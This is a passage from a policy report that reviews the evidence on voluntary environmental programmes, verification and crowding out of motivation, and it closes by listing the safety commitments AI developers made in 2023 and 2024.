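Without a measure of motivation from before the scheme, a survey can overestimate or underestimate how much motivation owners lost. In three imaginary cases, researchers score motivation from 0 to 10, and owners in an unpaid programme average 7 each time.

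| Paid owners before the scheme | Paid owners when surveyed | True effect of payment | Apparent effect, compared with unpaid owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 2 |
| 5 | 5 | None | Loss of 2 |
| 9 | 7 | Loss of 2 | None |

The missing baseline makes crowding out appear to have happened in the second case and hides a real loss in the third. The Bolivian researchers guarded against both errors by asking about values before the programme began.

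The Tasmanian sample was also unusual in that 39 per cent of respondents had postgraduate degrees, compared with 2 per cent of adults in the state. Conservation organisations and others advertised the survey through newsletters and Facebook groups, so landowners who had lost interest in conservation were probably less likely to see it or answer it.

Landowners' motives, even when accurately described, may be a poor guide to what happens on their land. Lund University's *Caring for forests not always connected to more biodiversity* describes a doctoral thesis based on 23 interviews. The thesis found that owners with strong ties to their forest do not necessarily do more for its wildlife. So a payment could change what owners say about nature without changing how they treat it.

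### The 2015 review and the experiments that followed

Several of these weaknesses also affect the studies behind an influential warning about payments. In *Motivation crowding by economic incentives in conservation policy*, Rode, Gómez-Baggethun and Krause (2015) reviewed 18 studies and found evidence of crowding out and, to a lesser extent, crowding in. They advised governments to find out what motivates people before introducing large-scale incentives, and to be cautious where the effect on motivation is very uncertain.

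An earlier version, *Economic incentives for biodiversity conservation* (2013), breaks down the results of 16 studies in more detail. Ten reported crowding out, but only three of those results were statistically significant. Four reported crowding in, one of them significantly. Rode and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the ten-to-four count, because more of the researchers had set out to find crowding out than crowding in.

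One of the three significant results came from the Colombian game with a weakly enforced limit. Rode and colleagues point out that players may have overestimated the risk of being fined at first and then learned that it was small. In that case, their restraint would have faded even if the rule had no effect on their motives.

In Tanzania, researchers asked people whether they would join a community activity. Fewer said yes when offered a small payment than when offered nothing, but a large payment increased the number. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model predicts this pattern if any payment causes a fixed loss of motivation. However, the choice was hypothetical. When the same team paid people to plant trees in a school yard, the paid workers reported less satisfaction than unpaid volunteers but worked just as hard.

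The third, a survey in a Mexican nature reserve, found that the longer a community had been in a PES programme, the more often its members gave economic reasons for conserving. They may have come to care less about nature, or they may have kept their other reasons and gained a financial one to mention. The communities that joined first may also have been more interested in money from the start.

Later reviews have not settled the matter. Akers and Yasué (2019), in *Motivational Crowding in Payments for Ecosystem Service Schemes*, looked across 74 schemes for features associated with stronger or weaker motivation. These patterns can suggest what to test but can't establish cause, because an agency may choose a type of payment based on how local people already feel about conservation. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector* (2019), a review of payments for ecosystem services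 in low- and middle-income countries, reports little empirical evidence that payments lead people to see environmental behaviour in terms of money.

The more recent studies isolate the effect of payments better than the 2015 review, which combined games, surveys and interviews and covered fines as well as payments. The meta-analysis by Vorlaufer and colleagues covers only payment games, and the Ugandan follow-up used a lottery. Both therefore deserve more weight on the effects of temporary payments, and neither found lasting crowding out on average.

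They are weaker evidence about payments that continue for decades. The Mexican survey is more relevant there because it compared communities by how long they had been paid, but it cannot establish that the payments caused the difference. A stronger study would interview owners before they receive an offer, then interview both those who accept and those who decline again over many years.

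## Evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes for companies

Companies are a closer comparison for AI developers than landholders are. Their public promises can win or lose them customers, and they often deal with a regulator that could replace a voluntary scheme with a law. Pollution programmes are also easier to evaluate than many conservation schemes. By the early 1990s US law required many manufacturers to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers can see the reported releases of both companies that joined a programme and companies that didn't.

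### A pledge on 17 chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the voluntary 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, the agency first wrote to 509 companies that together produced more than three-quarters of the releases, and a few months later to another 4,534. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 had joined.

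To join, a firm only had to file a plan for reducing its releases. The EPA did not enforce the targets, and firms could drop out without penalty. More than 82 per cent of members set themselves specific targets anyway.

The join rate was only 13 per cent, but the firms that joined accounted for 59 per cent of releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990. In Bolivia's Watershared programme, by contrast, many households joined, but the strictest agreements covered very little land. Assessing non-participation therefore requires knowing how much of the problem the joiners are responsible for, as well as how many joined.

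The EPA considered 33/50 a success and reported that the programme had met its 50 per cent target a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59 per cent among members and by 43 per cent among other firms. The selection problem makes it hard to say how much of this gap the programme caused. The 1988 baseline also made the programme look more effective than it was, because cuts that firms had made before the programme began counted towards the target.

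### Inspections, planned rules and other reasons to join

Innes and Sam compared 165 members with 160 non-members, all of them manufacturers that the EPA had invited in 1991.

| Average firm | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990, weighted by toxicity (million pounds) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Clean-air inspections in 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
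| Share of firms facing enforcement action in 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Hazardous waste sites for which the firm might be liable | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Innes and Sam found that firms with a recent history of inspections and enforcement were more likely to join. Members were much larger than non-members, so we would expect them to have had more inspections, but the finding held after adjusting for size, releases and other differences. Having faced an enforcement action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

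These firms had the most to gain from a friendlier regulator. The EPA had told companies that membership would make no difference to enforcement, but Innes and Sam found that it did. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the statistical method, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. These estimates allow for members' reduced pollution.

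So 33/50 gave firms an external incentive to join, contrary to its official terms. A firm that joined to face fewer inspections had little intrinsic motivation for the programme to crowd out.

The threat of regulation gave firms another reason to act. Coglianese and Nash note that before launching 33/50, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act. By joining, firms could start cutting releases in their own way and get technical help and public recognition. This resembles Dawson and Segerson's model, in which the threat of a tax sustains a voluntary agreement, except that the EPA's planned rules did not depend on whether the industry met its target.

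Innes and Sam also found that firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and found some evidence that firms joined to avoid boycotts. They found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers. This may be because few people knew which firms had joined, as even researchers had to make an effort to get the list.

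Managers' values can matter too. Coglianese and Nash studied Performance Track, a later EPA programme for environmental leaders, and found that members differed from non-members in how strongly their managers supported joining and how far the organisation saw environmental excellence as part of its identity. The main evaluations of 33/50 could not have detected a change in managers' values because they relied on records of pollution, inspections and company finances.

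Firms that joined Mexico's Clean Industry Program hired outside auditors to find breaches of environmental law and agreed a plan to fix them. Those that completed the plan received a certificate and two years without inspections. According to Coglianese and Nash, the programme attracted large, dirty plants that had already been fined. After the two years, members were as likely as non-members to be fined. That could mean the programme achieved nothing lasting, or that it brought some of the worst offenders up to the average.

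### Why estimates of the effect conflict

Innes and Sam estimate that membership cut releases by more than 45 per cent of members' 1990 level, with most of the reduction coming in 1992, the first full year. They tried to correct for selection by modelling which firms would join and adjusting the comparison accordingly.

The estimate looks high. In the sample, releases fell by an average of 50 per cent among members and 34 per cent among non-members between 1991 and 1995. If membership caused a reduction of 45 per cent, members would have made hardly any cuts without the programme, even though other firms cut their releases by a third. The comparison is rough because the figures use different kinds of average, but it suggests that the adjustment may have overstated the programme's effect.

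Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared 126 plants that had made their own commitments with 1,908 other plants owned by companies that had joined the programme. The EPA recognised a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. Releases fell by 46 per cent at the plants with their own commitments and by 43 per cent at the others. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that the plants with commitments would have cut their releases anyway, and that programmes that offer neither rewards nor penalties are unlikely to work.

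The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In one of Vidovic and Khanna's three main analyses, plants with their own commitments did have significantly lower releases. In another, the best estimate was a reduction of roughly 40 per cent, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of about 75 per cent to an increase of about 30 per cent, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or none. A larger sample of 8,583 plants also showed no significant effect, and when they applied another team's method, committed plants appeared to have slightly higher releases than expected.

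The two studies also measured different things. Innes and Sam tested whether a company's joining made a difference. Vidovic and Khanna's main comparison was between plants whose parent companies had all joined, so it could only show whether a plant's own commitment added anything. If a company spread its cuts evenly across its plants, this comparison would show no effect even if the programme had caused every cut. If inspectors became more lenient towards all of a member's plants, those without their own commitments would also have benefited as much as the rest.

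Findings also differ for other reasons. Coglianese and Nash report that Gamper-Rabindran found apparent benefits in the chemical industry, but that these disappeared when she excluded the two chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. In an earlier study, Vidovic and Khanna found that firms made most of the reductions before the programme started. In Innes and Sam's sample, however, members cut their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while non-members cut theirs by 35.5 per cent.

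Non-members may also have been a poor benchmark because the programme could have affected them. The technical advice that members received could have spread to other firms, and inspectors who spent less time on members could have spent more on non-members. If non-members cut their releases as a result, comparing them with members would understate the programme's effect. The planned air rules and the publication of each firm's releases put pressure on both groups, so the comparison would also miss most of the effect of that pressure.

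Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, propose that joining had opposite effects on different plants. Membership eased some of the pressure from regulators and the public, but it also exposed heavy polluters to accusations of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than they are. Heavy polluters that joined therefore had a strong reason to clean up, while lighter polluters could benefit from the reduced pressure without doing much.

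To test this, they compared plants that joined in 1991 with plants that never joined. They estimated that joining reduced releases by 55 per cent among heavier polluters but more than doubled them among lighter ones. The average effect was a reduction of 25 per cent.

This could explain some of the disagreement, since a study's result would depend on how many heavy polluters it included. But when Zhang and Khanna added plants that joined after 1991, they no longer found that lighter polluters increased their releases, and the average reduction rose to 43 per cent. So the evidence that heavy polluters improved is stronger than the evidence that lighter ones got worse.

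The 33/50 programme probably led some large polluters to cut their releases sooner or further than they otherwise would have. The size of its effect is still uncertain, and the 59 per cent fall in members' releases is a poor measure of it because releases were also falling quickly at other firms.

### What plants did after the programme ended

The EPA closed 33/50 in 1995, so researchers could study what members did afterwards. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2018), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. They distinguished between source reduction, or producing less waste, and recycling, recovering or treating waste after it is produced.

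While the programme was running, members adopted more practices for source reduction and for recycling, recovery and treatment than non-members did, even for chemicals the programme did not cover. After it ended, members still adopted more recycling, recovery and treatment practices, with a shift towards treatment. Their extra source reduction, which the EPA had particularly wanted to encourage, did not last.

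McGuire and colleagues call this "crowding out", meaning that less desirable methods replaced better ones. It would be evidence of lost motivation only if members did less source reduction than similar firms that had never joined. They found only that members stopped doing more than others, which is what we would expect if an incentive had ended.

A company that has bought treatment equipment can keep running it fairly cheaply, whereas finding new ways to produce less waste takes continued effort from engineers and managers. This difference may explain why treatment lasted and source reduction did not. The EPA also gave equal credit for reductions by any method, so members had no special reason to choose source reduction.

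The end of the incentive is therefore the simpler explanation, but the study cannot rule out some loss of motivation because it has no measure of managers' motives from before the programme.

### How many firms join other programmes

Most voluntary programmes attract a small share of the firms that could join. Coglianese and Nash give these figures:

| Programme | Members | Who could join |
|---|---|---|
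| Performance Track, at its peak in 2008 | About 575 facilities | Hundreds of thousands of US facilities |
| Eleven EPA programmes on greenhouse gases, 2006 | About 2,900 businesses in total | Businesses across the US economy |
| EU Eco-Management and Audit Scheme | About 4,100 organisations | Any organisation in the world |
| Energy Star, a US label for efficient products | More than 16,000 businesses | Makers of about 70 types of product, among others |

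The 33/50 programme shows why participation rates need careful interpretation. Most businesses produce little pollution, so a programme could leave out nearly all of them and still cover most of the pollution. But the EPA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that too few firms were joining the agency's greenhouse gas programmes to reduce emissions meaningfully.

Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the best rewards often have the fewest members. Governments don't want to give valuable benefits to undeserving firms, so they set demanding entry requirements, and few firms think the reward is worth the trouble. The relatively high participation in 33/50 has been attributed to how easy it was to join. The EPA tried to continue the programme with extra eligibility criteria but did not succeed.

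A government can't easily avoid this trade-off by loosening a programme's requirements, because an easy programme may attract firms that want the recognition but don't intend to change.

### Members that did no better than other firms

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known example. The industry started it to repair its reputation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Both companies that stayed out and members that did little could free ride on the industry's improved reputation.

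King and Lenox (2000) compared members of an industry's voluntary environmental programme with non-members. According to Zhang and Khanna's summary, they found that opportunism makes such a programme hard to sustain without explicit penalties, and suggested that non-members were under much more public pressure to reduce emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied the programme's early years and found that members' emissions rose relative to those of non-members. Researchers found no improvement even after the industry introduced outside certification.

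The suggestion about public pressure is plausible because, if membership reassures neighbours and customers, a member can reduce its efforts while its competitors still have to prove themselves. Weaker motivation among members' managers could produce the same emissions figures, but it isn't needed to explain them.

Two smaller programmes had similar problems. In WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce solid waste, Delmas and Keller found that some members free rode on the programme's reputation. Sustainable Slopes, run by the US ski industry, had no specific performance standards, outside checks or penalties in its early years. In 2004, Rivera and de Leon found that participating ski areas in the western United States tended to have worse environmental ratings from an independent group than non-participants. Resorts with poor records had more reason to want a green label, so this doesn't show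 that joining made them worse.

Coglianese and Nash describe other disappointing results:

- In the Strategic Goals Program, for metal finishers, most of the gains came before the programme began.
- Climate Wise, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, changed members' behaviour for at most one or two years.
- Some companies in the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their total emissions rose. They could choose which reductions to report, much as the Mexican landholders could choose which forest to enrol.
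- Many members of Performance Track did not meet their commitments, and some had more legal violations or toxic releases than the average for their sector.

The usual problem with these programmes was that membership brought benefits without requiring much change. In other cases, members broke their promises, as in Performance Track, or chose what to count, as in the greenhouse gas registry. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes have at best small effects, and work best when a government can check members' claims and might plausibly regulate if the programmes fail.

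### What the Amazon Soy Moratorium achieved

The Amazon Soy Moratorium was more successful than most of these programmes, but it collapsed in 2026. Soy traders, which buy soy from farmers to process or export, created it in 2006 under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers. They agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on land in the Brazilian Amazon cleared after a cut-off date, later set at July 2008.

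According to the Associated Press's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (2026), the pact used satellites and farm registers to detect new clearing, required traders to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and had independent auditors review traders' supplier lists every year.

Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) assessed the Amazon Soy Moratorium in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, published in *Science*. According to Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026), they estimate that in its first ten years the moratorium reduced deforestation by 35 per cent in areas at risk from soy farming, saving 1.8 million hectares of forest. Before the pact, nearly a third of the annual expansion of soy fields came from clearing forest. AFP reports that this share then fell almost to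 zero.

High participation helps explain this success. Farmers had little reason to clear forest for soy if nearly every major buyer would refuse the crop. Rausch told the news site Grist that there were few violations, especially in the early years, and that land cleared after 2008 lost its value to soy traders (*Without stronger government action, Brazil's low deforestation in the Amazon is unlikely to last*).

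The 35 per cent estimate warrants some caution. Researchers from WWF and Greenpeace helped write the study, and Greenpeace was part of the pact. The pact also covered only soy, so farmers could still clear forest for cattle. Much of the growth in soy came from planting on old pasture, which may have pushed some ranching into forest elsewhere.

Many farmers disliked the pact because it was stricter than Brazilian law. Landowners in the Amazon must preserve 80 per cent of their land but may clear the rest. Under the pact, traders would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land even if the clearing was legal. Rausch and colleagues argue that this restriction cost farmers little. Since 2008, landowners had legally cleared only about 739,000 hectares suitable for soy, mostly on properties that did not grow it. Farmers could also expand onto another 1.7 million hectares of suitable land that was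 already open.

### How a tax law broke up the pact

In 2024, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law to deny tax benefits and grants of public land to companies in agreements like the moratorium. Exame's *Moratória da soja entra em nova fase em 2026* (2026) reports that the law applies to companies whose agreements restrict farming in areas that environmental legislation does not protect. Companies can still stay in these agreements if they give up the benefits.

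Estimates of the money at stake vary widely. State auditors found that grain traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in tax incentives between 2019 and 2024, including about 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge. The president of the state's soy farmers' association, which had campaigned against the pact, told the Associated Press that the companies received about 4 billion reais (US$743.5 million) every year. That is roughly five times the annual average in the auditors' figures.

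The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after a temporary suspension by Brazil's Supreme Court expired. On 5 January, the governor announced that ABIOVE, the association of soy processors and traders, was leaving the pact along with major traders. ABIOVE's members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus. By that day, ABIOVE and about two-thirds of the companies in the pact had disappeared from the pact's website, as Mano, Andreoni and Romani report in *Les principaux négociants en céréales brésiliens quittent le pacte de conservation de l'Amazonie*. Rausch and colleagues write that most traders ended their commitments in early 2026.

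The timing strongly suggests that the tax law caused the exit. Most traders stayed in the pact while the law was suspended and left within days or weeks of its taking effect. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, had also investigated whether the pact was an illegal boycott of farmers. But a Supreme Court judge had frozen that case in November 2025, so it was a less immediate threat when the traders left.

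Jack and Jayachandran's model can explain this without any loss of motivation. The law made it more expensive to belong to the pact, so membership was no longer worthwhile for most traders, even if their managers cared about the forest as much as before. The traders had joined under outside pressure, and they left under stronger pressure to quit.

Companies are still barred from buying soy grown on illegally cleared land, but no law replaced the pact's ban on soy from legally cleared land. Greenpeace Brazil also pointed out that nothing required the traders to leave. Its campaign coordinator, cited in O Povo's *Processadoras de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026), calls the exit a business decision to protect tax benefits.

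### The pact's position in late 2026

The Supreme Court tried to mediate between farmers, industry, prosecutors and environmentalists to rescue the pact, but the talks ended in June 2026 without an agreement. On 12 August the court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws that penalised its members were constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, notes that ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense.

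The ruling removed the threat from the competition authority, CADE. It dismissed its case in September and closed it for good on 7 October, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse. But traders who rejoined the pact would still lose their tax benefits in Mato Grosso. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

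In January, European supermarkets including Tesco, Aldi and Lidl tried to preserve the pact's effect by writing to five of the largest traders that they would still reject soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008. Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória* reports that they asked each trader whether it would rejoin the pact independently and how it would check its supplies. ABIOVE had said that companies would now be responsible for their own environmental commitments. A trader could therefore sell deforestation-free soy to European customers and other soy elsewhere. This would weaken the pact's main advantage, which was that farmers had almost nowhere to sell soy from newly cleared land.

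It is too early to measure the damage from the end of the pact. Rausch and colleagues project that it will lead to an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years. In mid-2026, deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was at its lowest level in a decade, but farmers had had only a few months to respond, and the government had stepped up its own enforcement.

New laws in importing countries could replace part of the pact. In November 2026 the UK government proposed making companies check their supply chains for soy and other products linked to illegal deforestation (Defra's *Government to stamp illegal deforestation out of UK supply chains*). The government hopes to move to a deforestation-free standard eventually, but the proposed checks would still let companies buy soy grown on land that Brazilian farmers may legally clear.

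## Environmental evidence on verification

The Amazon Soy Moratorium had yearly audits and worked better than several US programmes that relied on members' own reports, but it also differed from them in many other ways. An experiment in India provides much better evidence on verification, because a lottery decided which factories faced stricter checks.

### Who hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors may lose customers by reporting high pollution and attract them with a reputation for leniency.

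Under the rules, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left 240 plants under the ordinary system and moved 233 to the new one, which had four parts:

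- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

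Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings for particulates (soot and dust) fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors put nearly three-quarters of plants in this narrow band, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. They reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, but 59 per cent were over it in the repeat readings.

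Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

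About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no reduction to about 0.4. It also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

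Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

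Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomized because every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time.

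The law required the audits, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about voluntary schemes. Plants that failed to submit a report risked closure, yet roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year. The new system made no clear difference to the submission rate, which was 70 per cent in each year, compared with 74 and then 64 per cent under the ordinary system.

If the Gujarat scheme had been voluntary, plants could have left it. The dirtiest plants, which improved the most, would have had the strongest reason to leave. A voluntary scheme may also lack anything like the regulator's power to cut off a plant's electricity, in which case an honest report would damage only the polluter's reputation.

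### Outside checks in voluntary programmes

Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 voluntary programmes to find out why some work better than others. They focused on governance quality, which they defined as the rigour of a programme's internal mechanisms. Programmes with better governance did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance.

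The financial result matters for recruitment because it gives firms a selfish reason to accept strict rules. But governance quality is broader than verification, so the finding doesn't show how much outside checks contribute by themselves. The comparison also draws on 103 studies but covers only 23 programmes, which differ in their industries, their rewards and the kinds of firms they attract.

A company that adopts the international standard ISO 14001 sets up a system for tracking and reducing its environmental impact, and an outside auditor certifies the system. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that adopting the standard improved their compliance with environmental law. *Covenants with weak swords*, an analysis of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others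 did.

These effects seem to be small. Coglianese and Nash point out that in Potoski and Prakash's research, certified facilities were out of compliance for only about one week less, on average, than other facilities. Firms also adopt the management system and the audit together, so comparing them with firms that adopted neither cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Responsible Care after 2005

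The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme allows a cleaner test because it ran for years before requiring outside checks. In its early years, members assessed themselves, and their emissions rose relative to those of non-members.

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs the programme in the United States, added a voluntary peer review in 1996. Reviewers from other chemical companies examined a member's management systems but did not measure emissions or check for breaches of the law. Two years later, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group asked members for information that the programme required them to share. Only 25 per cent of the facilities were willing and able to provide it, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

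In 2002 the council decided to make outside certification compulsory, partly because regulation had come to cover most of the programme's requirements. Debra Phillips, then the programme's managing director, wrote in the magazine *Quality Digest* that 87 per cent of the requirements went beyond regulation in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass audits at their headquarters and a sample of their plants. They then had to renew their certification every three years.

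Researchers compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities over the same period and reports no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

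The auditors' task probably explains much of the disappointing result on emissions. Certification required a company to have a system for setting and meeting environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, according to an earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). A plant with excellent procedures could therefore pass its audit while polluting as much as before. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors measured the pollution itself.

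Responsible Care also lacked a credible penalty. The council required members to follow the programme, but it had never expelled one for non-compliance, according to a 2000 study cited by Vidovic and colleagues. Companies in certification schemes of this kind also normally choose and pay their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

In their 2014 draft, however, Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little to accident prevention because chemical companies already had good reason to prevent explosions and leaks. Outside checks are most useful where breaking a promise is profitable and hard to notice.

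### Whether stricter checks drive members away

Strict checking should deter firms that don't expect to pass. That would improve the average quality of members but reduce the share of the industry that the scheme covers. The effect on pollution depends on what the firms that leave did while they were members.

Suppose an industry has five heavy polluters that each emit 20 tonnes a year and five light polluters that each emit 5. All ten firms join a voluntary scheme that asks each member for a 20 per cent cut but at first doesn't check whether they make it. The light polluters keep their promises, which saves 5 tonnes a year in total, and the heavy polluters do nothing. If the scheme then introduces checks that cause all the heavy polluters to leave, pollution stays the same, but customers can now trust that the remaining members are keeping their promises.

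If the heavy polluters had instead been making half of their promised cut, the unchecked scheme would save 15 tonnes. With checking, the saving would fall to 5 tonnes if all five left and stopped making cuts. If three stayed and made the full cut, it would rise to 17 tonnes, but if only two did, it would fall to 13. So checking can increase pollution when it drives out firms that were making only part of their promised cuts.

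The evidence on whether strict requirements deter participants is mixed. The EPA could not keep 33/50 going with tougher entry criteria, and some Mexican landholders did not want anyone to measure their forest, but stricter monitoring did not deter the Chilean fishers.

Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, combined 127 studies to see how a programme's strictness affects firms' decisions to join. They found that strictness encouraged profitable and highly visible firms to join but discouraged firms with experience of other voluntary programmes or quality management standards. It also reduced participation where informal pressure on firms was stronger.

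This only partly fits the idea that strict checks keep out weak performers. Profitable firms can more easily afford to comply, but firms with experience of similar programmes are unlikely to be the least capable. They may feel they already have enough certificates. A highly visible firm may also be a heavy polluter with a reputation to repair, in which case a strict scheme could attract the firms it needs.

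Responsible Care lost many members in the year certification began. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), a trade body with about 280 member companies, had used the programme under licence for 15 years. In September 2005 it announced that it was replacing Responsible Care with its own scheme, ChemStewards. According to Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move*, only about two dozen of its members also belonged to the American Chemistry Council, so roughly 250 companies were free to leave.

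SOCMA's new scheme, ChemStewards, also required outside verification, so its members may not have left because of the audits, despite the timing. Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* (2006) reports that SOCMA's president objected to a "one-size-fits-all" programme designed for large manufacturers. About half of SOCMA's members were small firms, and 40 per cent of those had no manager dedicated to environment, health and safety. ChemStewards let each company choose one of three levels. At the two lower levels, a company first assessed itself, then had an outsider review its documents, and had no on-site inspection until the third year.

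The departure probably had little effect on how much of the industry Responsible Care covered. The council had only a little over 120 members of its own, but Phillips put their share of US chemical production capacity at about 90 per cent. Both programmes have kept outside checks. The American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance* lists third-party audits among its requirements for members, and SOCMA's *ChemStewards White Paper 2026* describes third-party verification as part of the scheme's foundation.

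We know less about whether the firms that leave when checks arrive are the worst performers. Vidovic and colleagues' draft excluded plants that joined or left Responsible Care, which made the comparison cleaner but meant it could not show whether certification had driven out the dirtiest plants. *Join In... and Drop Out?*, a study of firms that quit voluntary programmes, found that firms that were more transparent and put in more effort were more likely to stay. Openness may strengthen a firm's commitment, or the most committed firms may have been more open from the start.

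### Checking and managers' motivation

Some members of the American Chemistry Council raised the possibility of crowding out during the debate over certification. They worried that certification would turn Responsible Care into a robotic process "focused on paperwork rather than ethics", in Phillips's words. Others objected to the cost during an economic downturn or did not want another audit. Phillips reported in 2006 that companies were generally having positive experiences with certification, but she ran the programme and had an interest in its success.

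None of the studies of Responsible Care measured managers' motivation, so they provide only indirect evidence of how certification affected it. If certification had seriously damaged motivation, members' emissions and accidents should have got worse compared with those of other chemical companies, but neither got detectably worse. A small loss of motivation could still have cancelled out a small benefit from the audits.

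In Gujarat, stricter checks reduced pollution overall, so any loss of goodwill had less effect than the added pressure to clean up. But these plants may have had little goodwill to lose. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. Companies that keep their promises out of conviction might respond worse to stricter checks, especially to an audit that looks only at their paperwork.

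## Which AI developers signed safety commitments and which stayed out

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so we can list who has made safety promises and who has not. Since 2023 developers have made such promises under four main agreements, each brokered or backed by governments:

- In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to President Biden's administration. As the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out, they agreed to red-team new models, meaning to probe them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They also agreed to report publicly on major releases and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies made similar promises in September.
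- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.
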